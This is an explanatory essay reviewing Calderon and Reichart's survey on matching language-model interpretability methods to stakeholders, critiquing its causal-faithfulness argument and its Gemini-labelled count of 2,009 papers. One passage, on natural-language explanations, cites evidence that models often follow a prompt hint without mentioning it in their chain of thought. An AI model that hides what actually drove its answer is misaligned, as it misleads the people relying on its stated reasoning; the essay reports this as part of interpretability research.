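# Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart on whom language-model interpretability should serve

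## Who needs explanations of language models, and what for?

Interpretability research studies how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. It has grown quickly in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems for human language, since large language models (LLMs) arrived. LLMs are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and can then carry out many language tasks. Physicians consult them about diagnoses, lenders use them to process credit applications, and social scientists use them to analyse what people write. A model's developers can read every number inside it without knowing why it scored one loan application as risky and another as safe.

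In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart (2024) argue that researchers should design methods for explaining language models with particular stakeholders in mind. Stakeholders are the people an explanation is for, such as developers, physicians, regulators, scientists or ordinary customers. The paper is half position paper and half survey. Calderon and Reichart sort existing methods by what stakeholders need, and count the methods used in about 2,000 papers from NLP and other fields.

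Calderon is a doctoral candidate at the Technion in Israel, advised by Reichart. Both work on causal methods, which estimate how a model's prediction would change if one thing in a text were different and everything else stayed the same. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used an LLM to write the altered texts. The two have also worked with psychologists on mental-health data. In a 2023 study, they and their colleagues predicted suicide risk from 177,220 images uploaded by 841 Facebook users. They fed plainly worded features, such as "photo of sad people", into a simple statistical model. This background is relevant to their survey because causal methods are among those it recommends.

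Calderon and Reichart posted the paper online in July 2024, revised it in February 2025 and published it that April at NAACL 2025, a major NLP conference held in Albuquerque. NAACL's *Best Paper Awards* (2025) list it as the winner for the interpretability and analysis track, chosen blind by the track's senior area chairs. The overall Best Paper Award went to a benchmark for evaluating language models.

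Calderon and Reichart cite eight interpretability surveys from 2019 to 2024, which together review hundreds of methods. They complain that such surveys are technical and often overlook the people who will use the results. A catalogue of techniques is little help to a physician deciding whether to rely on a single prediction about a patient.

### What counts as an explanation

People in the field use its vocabulary inconsistently. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 researchers and industry practitioners about what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Seven said the words were interchangeable, while others insisted on a clear distinction. Ten associated explainability with the reasons for a model's output, and ten associated interpretability with the model's inner workings. The academics varied more in their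 usage than the practitioners did.

Calderon and Reichart use the two words for the same thing. They define an interpretability method as "any approach that extracts insights into a mechanism of the NLP system". A mechanism is a process that relates two states of the system, and a state is the data at any stage of processing, such as the raw text, the numbers in some layer of the network, or the final output. A mechanism can therefore be the whole model, which relates a sentence to the output, or a single layer, such as the fourth, which relates the third layer's representations to its own. A method need not account for everything that a mechanism does. For example, a scientist may only want to know how the tone of a social media post affects its popularity.

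An explanation requires somebody to extract an insight and communicate it to the stakeholders "in understandable terms", by which Calderon and Reichart mean at a suitable level of abstraction. One can describe an input text word by word, with a summary, or with a list of the concepts it conveys. An account of individual neurons may be understandable to a developer but useless to a bank's customer.

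Calderon and Reichart use SHAP to illustrate the difference between an interpretability method and an explanation. SHAP is a popular software tool that scores each part of an input, usually each word, by its importance to a prediction. Computing the scores is an interpretability method, while displaying them in a chart with guidance on how to read it is an explanation. The idea comes from Tim Miller, who in 2017 distinguished attributing an outcome to causes from explaining it to someone, which also involves choosing which causes to mention and putting them in context. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) similarly separates a record of a model's behaviour from the explanations one can derive from it for different audiences.

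Calderon and Reichart deliberately define an interpretability method very broadly, because a stricter definition would exclude methods that give some people all they need. They have in mind a regulator who only needs to check that a model performs about equally well on two groups of people, and who can do this without knowing the cause of any single decision. Similarly, a developer may want to understand one component in order to modify it and have no interest in the rest.

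Calderon and Reichart's definition of an interpretability method is broad enough to include comparing a model's performance on two groups. This is ordinary testing, and if it counts as interpretability, it is hard to think of a careful evaluation that does not. The comparison might show that a model makes more mistakes about women than about men, but it would not show why, which a woman whose application the model had rejected would presumably want to know. The definition also does not require an insight to reflect accurately how the model reached its output. Calderon and Reichart treat this quality, faithfulness, separately. Their definition of an explanation mentions stakeholders, but their definition of a method does not, which is odd for a paper that is mostly about methods and has stakeholders in its title.

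### Four reasons to want one

Calderon and Reichart group the reasons for wanting interpretability into four perspectives, which they call algorithmic, business, scientific and social.

The algorithmic perspective is that of developers, who want to build better models. They can learn from a test score how often a model fails, but not why. Some work in this area leads directly to a repair, as when Dai and colleagues (2022) used importance scores to locate neurons associated with particular facts, then modified those neurons to change what the model had stored. Other work is diagnostic, such as a study by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), including Reichart, who assembled examples containing facts that a particular LLM had not already learned. Further training on these examples made the model hallucinate more, that is, produce more false statements.

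The business perspective covers the most varied group: companies, the professionals and managers who make decisions with a model's help, regulators and end-users. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, so a lender that processes applications with a language model needs a way to make sure the model complies, if only to avoid penalties. In other cases the regulator wants the explanation itself, and Calderon and Reichart cite the "right to explanation" in the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. They also include explanations that companies offer to win trust, such as Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad" tool.

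These business aims can conflict. A company that explains itself to improve its reputation wants to reassure its customers, while a regulator wants to find out whether they should be reassured. An explanation could serve the company well but the regulator badly, and putting both aims under one heading makes this conflict easy to miss.

From the scientific perspective, the model is a way to learn about something else, usually people. Lissak and colleagues (2024), again including Reichart, examined how an NLP model represented Facebook posts and identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal ideation. Calderon and Reichart point out that a correlation can be enough for this purpose, because the researchers can then test their hypothesis in a controlled experiment. The lender, by contrast, has to answer for decisions its model is already making.

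The social perspective concerns fairness, ethics and safety. Models learn from text that contains human prejudices, and interpretability can help show whether a model has learned them. Attanasio and colleagues (2023), whom Calderon and Reichart cite, used it to guide their work on reducing gender bias in machine translation. The stakeholder is society as a whole, which can accept or reject a model depending on how well the model fits its values. This is the vaguest of the four perspectives because auditors, courts or journalists have to read the explanations on society's behalf, and each would want something different.

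Calderon and Reichart acknowledge that the perspectives overlap, especially the algorithmic one. A developer who corrects a model's errors may also make it fairer or more useful to the business that runs it, and a company that promotes fairness may gain its customers' trust. Calderon and Reichart classify their credit example under business because the lender wants to obey the law, but the law has a social purpose, and a developer would have to fix a discriminatory model. The perspective alone therefore does not determine what sort of explanation to provide. That also depends on who will receive it and how much they understand about NLP models, so Calderon and Reichart consider the audience as well as the objective.

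### Was it the first?

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, had been asking for years who needs explanations before Calderon and Reichart wrote the paper they describe as "first-of-its-kind".

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies about machine learning in general. It distinguishes three roles. Model builders design and test a model. Model breakers, such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, check that it behaves as it should. Model consumers use its outputs to make decisions. One person can play several of these roles. The interviewees described much of interpretability as a negotiation between colleagues, not just a property of a model. A data scientist had to earn the trust of a compliance team or a physician as well as understand the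 model.

Their study was not specific to language, but *Who needs to know what, when?* (Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) was a stakeholder study of NLP, published three years before the survey. In August and September 2019, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 30 employees of a large technology company, all of whom had worked on text projects and had explained to somebody else how such systems work. The researchers mapped who needed explanations and how those needs changed over the life of a project, from the first model to deployment and after.

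In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) set out a research agenda organised around stakeholders. These included developers, business decision-makers, regulators, end-users, and people who are affected by a model but never use it. For example, if a journalist writes an article with an LLM's help, the people named in the article have an interest in how the model works. Calderon and Reichart class clients and customers who face a decision about themselves as end-users, but someone who only appears in an article is hard to place in their scheme.

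*Beyond Expertise and Roles*, by Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), is probably the most thorough of the earlier works. They objected to schemes that sort people by job or expertise and then infer their needs from that. A doctor and a patient are both "end users" of a diagnostic tool, but they differ in what they know and what they want from it. Suresh and colleagues therefore described knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (theory), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. Needs have three levels: two long-term goals (understanding and trust), seven shorter-term objectives, and the immediate tasks that serve them. They applied the framework to 58 papers about interpretability systems or their users.

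Their objection partly applies to Calderon and Reichart. The survey avoids the crudest version of the mistake by separating the objective from the audience. But it assigns the job of improving models to developers, whereas Suresh and colleagues point out that people with no training in machine learning may be the best placed to notice an error, because they suffer from it. Two of the seven objectives, contesting a decision and finding out how one's data is being used, don't clearly belong to any of the four perspectives. The survey's main division, between developers and everyone else, is also coarser than anything in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*.

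Calderon and Reichart's work is new in combining two things. It ties stakeholders' needs to the technical properties of methods for text, and it counts the methods used in 2,009 papers. None of these four earlier works has a count close to that scale. The claim to be first therefore seems fair for the review and the count together, but too generous for the stakeholder's point of view.

The two approaches also have different limitations. Interviewers can ask people what they need, but they reach only a few people, and often not the right ones. Of the 22 people whom Hong and colleagues interviewed, 17 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and Dhanorkar and colleagues could not interview clients or end-users. A count of papers is much broader, but it shows only which methods researchers chose. They may have chosen a method because it met a need or because it was easy to install.

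Calderon and Reichart's largest omission is presentation. They define an explanation as extracting an insight and communicating it, but they deal mainly with the extraction. They acknowledge this, and give as their reason that they are writing for NLP researchers, who mostly work on methods. They list the forms that results can take (scores, visualisations, examples and text) but do not discuss how each form affects different stakeholders.

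This is a reasonable way to limit a long paper, but practitioners report a good deal of trouble with communication. Several of the people who spoke to Hong and colleagues complained of a "curse of knowledge", meaning that the builders of a model could not tell what their colleagues did not know. Even when they could, they struggled to get the point across, with or without charts. The interviews by Dhaini and colleagues, which ran from December 2023 to September 2024, suggest that little had changed. Eleven of the 15 interviewees found their current methods insufficient. The sample is too small to support a percentage, but the difficulties they described are familiar. An explanation that made sense to them could be unclear to a client or a project partner, and the industry experts proposed, among other remedies, tailoring explanations to the person receiving them.

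## How does the survey match methods to stakeholders?

Calderon and Reichart match methods to stakeholders indirectly, through six properties that describe each method. They argue that a stakeholder's purpose determines which values of those properties to look for. They then sort existing methods into seven families, which they call paradigms, and list the properties typical of each. A physician who wants to understand one prediction can rule out three families because those explain only a model's general behaviour.

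### Six properties

The mechanism is the part of the system that a method explains. Most methods explain the whole system, from input to output, and Calderon and Reichart think most stakeholders want this. Other methods explain how the model represents its input internally, or what a component such as a neuron does. Developers need these methods when they want to change a component, and some scientists also use them. Neuroscientists compare a model's internal representations with brain activity, and social scientists group the representations of many texts to track opinion on subjects such as COVID-19 vaccines.

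For end-users, Calderon and Reichart favour explanations based on concepts, such as the writer's gender or a patient's cough, over word-by-word ones. Readers can't take in a score for every word of a long document at a glance, as they can highlighted regions of a photograph. Concepts also make it easier to generalise, since two patients' notes may both describe a cough but share few words.

An explanation's scope is either local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour over all the data. Calderon and Reichart say that customers and physicians need local explanations because they are dealing with a decision about one person. Business decision-makers and scientists generally want global ones, which reveal trends. Global explanations also matter more from the social perspective, although local evidence can gradually build a global picture. Developers may want a local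 explanation of a puzzling failure and a global one of a component they hope to improve.

The property called time is when an explanation arises. A post-hoc method produces it after the prediction, usually from outside the model. An intrinsic, or built-in, explanation arises during the prediction, and the model relies on it. Calderon and Reichart think built-in explanations could serve all stakeholders better because they aim to be more faithful and easier to understand. However, built-in explanations restrict the model's design and may make it less accurate. Users' preferences are not much help in choosing between the two types. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, a study of medical images, doctors preferred built-in explanations, but their comments suggested that they had superficial reasons and had not really understood the explanations.

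Methods differ in the access they need to a model. Model-agnostic methods use only its inputs and outputs, while model-specific methods may use its internal workings. Regulators would prefer model-agnostic methods, which let them apply the same test to every model. So would a developer who wants to rank several models by their susceptibility to gender bias. But these methods cannot explain what happens inside a model.

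Calderon and Reichart also call a method model-specific if its training requires the model being explained, which makes some popular tools hard to classify. LIME, a tool similar to SHAP, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs for altered versions of the input. It uses only inputs and outputs, but it cannot train the simple model without the complex one, so it seems to be both model-agnostic and model-specific.

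Presentation, the form that the results take, depends partly on the method, since not every method supports every form.

The remaining property is whether a method is causal. Calderon and Reichart want causal methods for decision-makers and end-users, whom a misleading explanation could harm.

### Seven families of methods

Feature attribution methods, such as SHAP and LIME, score the parts of the input by importance. Some remove or mask words and measure the change in the output, while others trace the output back through the network.

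Probing trains a small classifier on a model's internal representations to test whether they contain a particular property, such as a grammatical feature. Calderon and Reichart group it with clustering, which sorts the representations without anyone choosing a property in advance. Mechanistic interpretability studies what neurons, layers and connections do, for example by altering a neuron's activity and measuring the effect. Diagnostic sets are test examples that target a particular strength, weakness or bias.

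Counterfactual methods change one thing in a text, hold everything else equal and compare the predictions. Some look for a small edit that reverses the prediction, to show the user what would have changed it. Adversarial attacks do this with edits that people barely notice, such as a typo. Other counterfactual methods change a concept and measure how much the prediction changes.

Natural-language explanations are texts in which a model justifies its own output. They include the step-by-step reasoning known as chain of thought. Self-explaining models have a structure that people can follow. For instance, a concept bottleneck model uses a neural network to extract concepts from a text and feeds them into a simple statistical model, whose weights show how much each concept affects the prediction.

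| Family | Mechanism explained | Scope | Time | Access | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Input to output; sometimes concept to output | Local | Post-hoc | Specific or agnostic | Scores, visualisation |
| Probing and clustering | Input to internal representation | Global | Post-hoc | Specific | Scores |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Internal components | Global | Post-hoc | Specific | Visualisation |
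| Diagnostic sets | Input to output | Global | Post-hoc | Agnostic | Scores |
| Counterfactuals | Input to output or concept to output | Local or global | Post-hoc | Specific or agnostic | Scores, examples |
| Natural-language explanations | Input to output | Local | Built in | Specific | Text |
| Self-explaining models | Input to output, often by way of concepts | Local or global | Built in | Specific | Scores, examples, text |

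The table has no column for causality because methods within the same family differ on it. Calderon and Reichart also allow for exceptions to the other entries. Only counterfactuals can explain in terms of concepts at either scope and with either kind of access, which helps explain why Calderon and Reichart think so highly of them.

### An illustration

Suppose that a hospital has a model that reads patients' notes and gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 1. Let f be the model. The effect of a concept on one patient's score is the prediction after a change minus the prediction before it:

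effect = f(note after the change) − f(note before the change)

The change is to add to each note that the patient lives alone. The first patient's score rises from 0.52 to 0.66, the second's from 0.31 to 0.36 and the third's from 0.80 to 0.82. The three local effects are therefore 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02, and the global effect is their average, 0.07.

The first patient's physician needs that patient's own figure, 0.14, which is twice the average of 0.07. For the third patient, the average would be more than three times too high. A scientist who wants to know how the model treats social isolation in general would use the average, but it describes the model and does not show that living alone puts patients at risk.

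A regulator might change the patient's sex instead and run the same pairs of notes through several hospitals' models. An average change close to zero would not show that a model ignores sex, since a rise of 0.10 for some patients and a fall of 0.10 for others would cancel out. A developer who thinks the model gives too much weight to living alone can see from the scores that there is a problem, but would have to examine the model's internal components to find where it is.

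The average of 0.07 comes from comparing two versions of the same note. Researchers often lack such pairs, and may instead compare the average scores of notes that do and don't mention living alone. But patients who live alone may be older on average, and the model may also give older patients higher scores. The difference between the two groups could then be 0.20, even though living alone contributes only 0.07. Age is a confounder in this example because it is linked to living alone and also affects the prediction.

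Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, introduced the average effect as a way to explain a model. They argued that global explanations are much more vulnerable to confounding than local ones, because they summarise many examples in which concepts tend to occur together. In one experiment, they trained a network to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones. Ninety percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, but with enough data the network learned not to use colour. Recolouring a bar left the prediction unchanged, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a correlation-based method, nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0, although it had given a score of zero when both colours were equally common in each class.

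### Does faithfulness require causal methods?

Calderon and Reichart argue that people who make decisions with a model need faithful explanations, and that establishing causality is essential to faithfulness.

The first claim is easy to accept. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model did not use.

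The case for causality begins with the difference between what a model encodes and what it uses. Probing might show that the hospital model's representations encode the patient's sex, but the risk score may not depend on it. Testing this requires changing the patient's sex in the note and checking whether the score changes.

Calderon and Reichart also cite a theorem from the paper in which Gat and colleagues used an LLM to write altered texts. The theorem concerns the true average effect of changing a concept C from c to c′:

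CaCE(C) = E[f(x) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(x) | do(C = c)]

E stands for an average, and "do" means that someone sets the concept to a value instead of finding texts that already have it. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if, on average over possible datasets, it scores one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. The sizes of the scores do not matter. For example, if experience affects a hiring model's decisions more than gender does, an order-faithful method must rank experience higher.

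They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. They define an approximate counterfactual as a text for which the model's prediction equals its prediction for the true counterfactual, plus an error that averages zero. The method's expected score therefore equals the true effect, so ranking by either gives the same order.

This result depends heavily on the assumption about errors. If an LLM that adds "lives alone" to patients' notes also tended to make the patients sound frailer, its errors would all push the score in one direction, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

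The method also needs a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, and the effect must be computable from it. An expert in the subject typically draws the graph. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient whose cough may cause a sore throat. To measure the cough's direct effect on a diagnosis, one weakens the cough and keeps the sore throat fixed, whereas the total effect includes any resulting change in the sore throat. When they asked GPT-4 for edits that measure the total effect, it changed the sore throat in some cases and not in others, and they acknowledge that an LLM may not do this in the right proportions.

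The theorem also covers non-causal methods, which Gat and colleagues define as those that use only the existing texts, the model's predictions for them and the value of the concept in each. For any data-generating process, they show how to construct a slightly different process and a new model for which such a method ranks some pair of changes wrongly. They do this by adding a hidden confounder and choosing a model that makes the same predictions as the original on ordinary data but responds differently to interventions. A non-causal method gives the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

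This proves that a failure is always possible, but not that failures are common. Gat and colleagues write that non-causal methods "can occasionally fall short", but Calderon and Reichart cite them as having shown that such methods "often fail". Jacovi and Goldberg had already criticised this style of argument because every explanation simplifies the model, so one can always find a case where it goes wrong. They proposed instead to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input.

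The theorem is limited in two other ways. It does not strictly apply to LIME and SHAP, which run the model on altered texts. Gat and colleagues list these tools among intervention-based methods, though the tools alter individual features rather than concepts. The second limit is that order-faithfulness concerns average effects, so the theorem does not guarantee a correct explanation for any single patient. This gap is significant because Calderon and Reichart use the theorem to support the needs of decision-makers and end-users, who mostly want local explanations.

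The experiments are better evidence that counterfactuals are useful in practice. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect, such as the service, changed and the rest stayed the same, which gave them a collection of 15,089 texts. They could then compare the actual change in a model's predictions with the change an explanation method estimated. Most of the methods they tested did no better than a simple baseline that used a rough counterfactual, a different real review with the desired combination of aspects.

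Gat and colleagues used the same collection to test counterfactuals written by an LLM. With no examples to follow, the LLM's texts gave an average error of 0.32, compared with 0.66 for a randomly chosen review with the desired value of the concept. The best method of matching each review to a similar one had an error of 0.52. Reichart is an author of both papers, and later work has tested causal methods further. Restaurant reviews are also an easy case because they are short and there were only four aspects to track. It is therefore fairly clear what it means to hold everything else equal, which would be much harder with a patient's notes.

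Calderon and Reichart exempt scientists who only want a hypothesis to test, since a correlation can suggest one. If the correlation is misleading, the result is a wasted experiment. This seems reasonable as long as somebody runs the experiment. Scientists generally want global explanations, which are the most vulnerable to confounding.

### Where the scheme strains

Calderon and Reichart write that physicians "must rely on local explanations". *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, found that health professionals did focus more on local explanations than on global ones. But clinicians often want both. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, physicians and nurses discussed a tool that warns when hospital patients may be deteriorating. They wanted to know both what was changing a particular patient's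 score and how the tool worked in general. One physician asked which words and phrases it looked for, and how many notes it read.

*Joining Forces for Pathology Diagnostics with AI Assistance* (2024) suggests a better rule, which is to choose an explanation's scope according to the task. Pathologists need local explanations while diagnosing a case, and global explanations help people decide whether to acquire a system. One person may do both. Calderon and Reichart already reason this way about developers, so they could easily extend the rule to physicians.

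Calderon and Reichart's treatment of natural-language explanations is harder to fix. They class all such explanations as built in, which by their definition means that the model relies on them, but they also note that researchers consider these explanations unfaithful. One would expect an explanation that the model relies on to be at least partly faithful.

This family groups together very different arrangements. Some systems write an explanation and then predict from the explanation alone, so the prediction has to depend on it. With chain of thought, the model has access to both the question and its own reasoning when it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that the model can therefore bypass the reasoning, which may still look plausible. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models frequently follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning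 it, although their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to perform well. Other systems answer first and explain afterwards. Their explanations are post-hoc by Calderon and Reichart's definition, since the model cannot have relied on text it had not yet written.

Jacovi and Goldberg advised treating built-in interpretability as an unproven claim and testing it the same way as a post-hoc explanation. On that view, a physician has no more reason to trust a model's written reasoning than a chart of SHAP scores until someone has checked whether changing the reasoning changes the answer.

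## What did 2,009 papers show about who uses which methods?

Calderon and Reichart's classification suggests which methods different people should choose. To see which methods researchers had actually used, they counted the methods in 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024. The counts clearly show that researchers outside NLP rarely study a model's internal components, but are much weaker evidence about who prefers local or global explanations, largely because of how Calderon and Reichart labelled the papers.

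### Collecting and labelling the papers

Calderon and Reichart searched Semantic Scholar, an online index of academic papers, for a long list of phrases such as "LLM interpretability" and "explainable NLP". They kept a paper if its title or abstract contained a term about language models, such as "BERT" (an older model), and one about interpretability. This left 14,676 papers. The interpretability terms were loose and included "understanding", which appears in many abstracts that have nothing to do with explaining a model.

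Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google LLM, then labelled each paper from its title and abstract alone. The labels covered whether the paper was relevant, its field, its family of methods, whether the explanation was local or global, and several other properties. Each paper received only one family, even if it used several methods. Calderon and Reichart ran Gemini three times and took the majority answer. About one paper in seven was relevant, with 1,495 from NLP and computer science and 514 from other fields.

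After looking at 20 labelled papers, Calderon and Reichart used automatic rules to correct the labels on the rest. For example, Gemini often misclassified models such as BERT as LLMs, so they discarded its LLM labels and searched the abstracts for words like "LLM" and "ChatGPT" instead. They counted years from June to June, so "2024" ends in June 2024.

### What the counts show

The table gives the share of papers for each type of method over the whole decade. Calderon and Reichart counted some methods, such as SHAP and LIME, separately from the families they belong to.

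| Method | NLP and computer science (1,495 papers) | Other fields (514 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, apart from SHAP and LIME | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| SHAP and LIME | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Natural-language explanations | 14.8% | 15.0% |
| Probing | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| Clustering | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 11.2% | 1.8% |
| Self-explaining models | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| Traditional models, such as decision trees | 0.6% | 2.5% |
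| Adversarial attacks | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Other counterfactuals | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Diagnostic sets | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Unknown | 4.3% | 7.4% |

The clearest difference is in mechanistic interpretability, with 167 papers in NLP and nine in all other fields combined. Seven of those nine date from the last two years. Feature attribution is the most common family of methods both inside and outside NLP. With SHAP and LIME included, it accounts for 37% of the papers in NLP and 48% of those in other fields.

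The two largest families of methods within NLP changed considerably, though Calderon and Reichart describe the trends there as generally stable. Feature attribution fell from about 45% of NLP papers in 2017 to about 30% in 2024, while natural-language explanations rose from about 10% to 25%. Calderon and Reichart attribute the rise to models' growing ability to generate text.

Causal methods, which Calderon and Reichart consider essential for people who make decisions, account for 5.2% of NLP papers (roughly 78) and 1.9% of papers outside NLP (roughly 10). Only about 2% of papers explain a model in terms of concepts.

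The fields outside NLP also differ from one another. In neuroscience, which relies on probing for comparisons with brain activity, 64% of papers use the method. The percentages imply that this is only about 18 of about 28 papers, but those 18 are more than half of all the probing papers outside NLP. In the remaining fields, only about 3% of papers use probing.

One of the survey's headline findings is wrong as stated. According to its introduction, "nearly half" of the papers outside NLP use natural-language explanations. That figure is 48.7%, and it covers only papers from 2023 and 2024 whose abstracts mention an LLM. The percentages imply about 56 papers out of 115. Of the roughly 160 other outside papers from those years, only about ten used natural-language explanations. The share for all outside papers is therefore about 24% in those two years, and it is 15.0% for the whole decade.

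Natural-language explanations still surged outside NLP, where about 66 of the 77 papers on them appeared in the last two years. The same happened in NLP, where their share for those years was about 21%. Developers and non-developers seem to have taken up these explanations at much the same rate.

The figures on scope also only partly match the survey's account. Calderon and Reichart describe social scientists as preferring global explanations, yet 57.7% of papers in the social sciences, economics and education use local ones, about the same share as in NLP (57.3%). Medicine and psychology do lean towards local explanations, at 66.5%, and 75% of neuroscience papers use global ones.

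### How far can one trust the labels?

One of the two authors checked Gemini's labels by labelling 100 randomly chosen papers by hand. The two sets of labels agreed on the family of methods for 92% of papers, on the mechanism for 93%, on access for 92% and on scope for 81%. The survey's main text reports agreement above 90% for every property, but scope reaches that level only if disagreements involving an "unknown" label are excluded.

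The figures for scope are even less reliable, because Gemini often answered "unknown" and Calderon and Reichart then filled in the answer according to the method's family. They labeled feature attribution and natural-language explanations local, and probing, diagnostic sets and mechanistic interpretability global. This is a sensible guess about any one paper, but it means that the figures for scope partly repeat the figures for families. Researchers in a field that does a lot of probing will appear to want global explanations. Neuroscience's 75% therefore adds little evidence about what neuroscientists prefer.

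The data on access has the same weakness. When Gemini could not determine whether SHAP or LIME needed access to the model's internals, Calderon and Reichart entered "model-specific", although these tools are hard to classify. They count 80% of the papers outside NLP as model-specific, but a regulator looking for methods that apply to any model has reason to treat that figure with caution.

The survey's definition of clustering covers only a model's internal representations, but the prompt also allowed "other clustering techniques such as Topic Modeling". Social scientists often use topic modeling to find themes in a collection of documents, which is a way to study the documents rather than explain a model. This could account for some of the difference between 2.3% in NLP and 9.7% outside it.

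The causal category is probably too narrow. The prompt based it on whether the abstract mentions that the method is causal, so the count could miss a paper that altered neurons and measured the effect but did not use the word in its abstract. The true share of causal methods may be well above 5.2% in NLP, where most of the mechanistic work is.

The search also likely missed some papers. Its phrases are general terms about interpretability, transparency and trust, and none names a mechanistic technique, such as tracing circuits or altering activations. Papers on these techniques that don't use the search phrases would be harder to find. Since most such work is in NLP, a better search might widen the gap between NLP and other fields. It might also find work by neuroscientists who examine the inside of language models without calling it interpretability.

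The prompt's definition of relevance appears to contain a mistake. It first covers any paper that uses, presents or proposes an interpretability method, but the next sentence, read literally, excludes a paper that "uses one to explain results". Any resulting errors would mostly affect fields outside NLP, where researchers are more likely to apply an existing method than to invent one. Calderon and Reichart report that 96% of the papers Gemini accepted were relevant, but they give no corresponding figure for the 12,667 it rejected.

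### A stricter test from the same authors

Six months after posting the survey, Calderon and Reichart proposed a more demanding way to decide whether an LLM can replace human labellers. Their paper with Dror, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), cites the survey as an example of LLMs labelling papers for a literature review.

Their test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items. It sets aside one person at a time and compares how well that person and the LLM agree with the others. The LLM gets a small allowance because it is cheaper than a person, and it wins the comparison if it then does significantly better. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each aspect of the labels separately, since an LLM may be good at one and bad at another.

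The survey's check would not qualify because it had only one human labeller, though it had enough papers. Without a second labeller, there is no human agreement rate to compare the LLM's figures with. Its 81% agreement on scope could be impressive or poor, depending on whether two experts would agree 75% or 95% of the time. For cases with a single expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting some non-experts and testing whether the LLM matches the expert better than they do, but the survey had no such group.

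They also warn about labels that are nearly always the same. In one of their datasets, 89% of the items had the top score, so giving every item that score would be right 89% of the time. The survey's causal label has the same problem. Gemini agreed with the human on all 100 papers, but only about 4% of the papers in the survey are causal. A labeller who never chose "causal" would have been right about 96% of the time, and a random sample of 100 would contain only about four causal papers that could distinguish Gemini from that labeller.

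Calderon and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, among other models. Without examples to follow, it passed on five of ten datasets, but on none of the three labelled by experts. These tasks included rating summaries and judging emotional support for queer teenagers, which have little in common with classifying abstracts, so the result does not show that the survey's labels are bad. But the model's general capability is not enough reason to assume they are good.

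Newer models still need to be checked. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Calderon and Reichart, tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% with the best prompting technique for each. The result depended mainly on the task.

Omar and colleagues' version would suit a literature survey. Every item still needs at least three human labels, but the same people don't have to label every item, so a research group could divide the abstracts among its members. About 100 items are often enough. The original check involved 900 judgments, nine for each paper, and this one would take at least 2,700. That is a lot of work, but much less than labelling 2,009 papers by hand.

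Some of the survey's findings would hold despite labelling errors of the size it reports. If 8% of the family labels outside NLP are wrong, about 41 papers are in the wrong family. Even if all 41 belonged under mechanistic interpretability, its share outside NLP would rise only from 1.8% to 9.7%, still below the 11.2% in NLP. This calculation assumes the 8% is accurate, although a random sample of 100 would include only about 26 papers from outside NLP. Differences of a few percentage points, such as those in scope between NLP and most other fields, could easily be due to labelling errors.

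### Researchers are not patients

Even perfect labels would only show what researchers did in their papers. Calderon and Reichart use a paper's field as a proxy for its stakeholders, treating those in NLP and computer science as developers and those in other fields as non-developers. They admit in a footnote that other fields have developers and NLP has non-developers, but maintain that the main distinction still applies.

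It probably does for a comparison this coarse, but some cases are awkward. Research on how ordinary people use explanations often comes from human-computer interaction, a branch of computer science, so it counts as work for developers. A programmer who builds a model to read clinical notes and writes about it for a medical audience counts as a non-developer.

The larger difficulty is that most of the stakeholders in the survey's first half, such as patients and loan applicants, do not write papers in that role. Regulators are also hard to find in the data, because the prompt gave Gemini 11 fields to choose from, and these did not include law or business. A medical researcher may choose a method because reviewers will recognise it, while the physician who later uses the model may want something different. The counts are evidence about medical researchers, but they show little directly about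 doctors and still less about patients.

Journals and conferences also favour new work. A bank that has produced the same type of SHAP chart for every loan decision since 2020 would have nothing new to publish, so the papers probably underrepresent routine use of established tools.

### Low interest or low supply?

Calderon and Reichart find that non-developers rarely use mechanistic interpretability, causal methods or concept-level methods. They think mechanistic interpretability is rare outside NLP mainly because non-developers "care less about model internals" and more about how inputs lead to outputs. They expect non-developers to benefit from causal and concept-level methods, and think non-developers rarely use them mainly because NLP researchers have not done enough to develop them.

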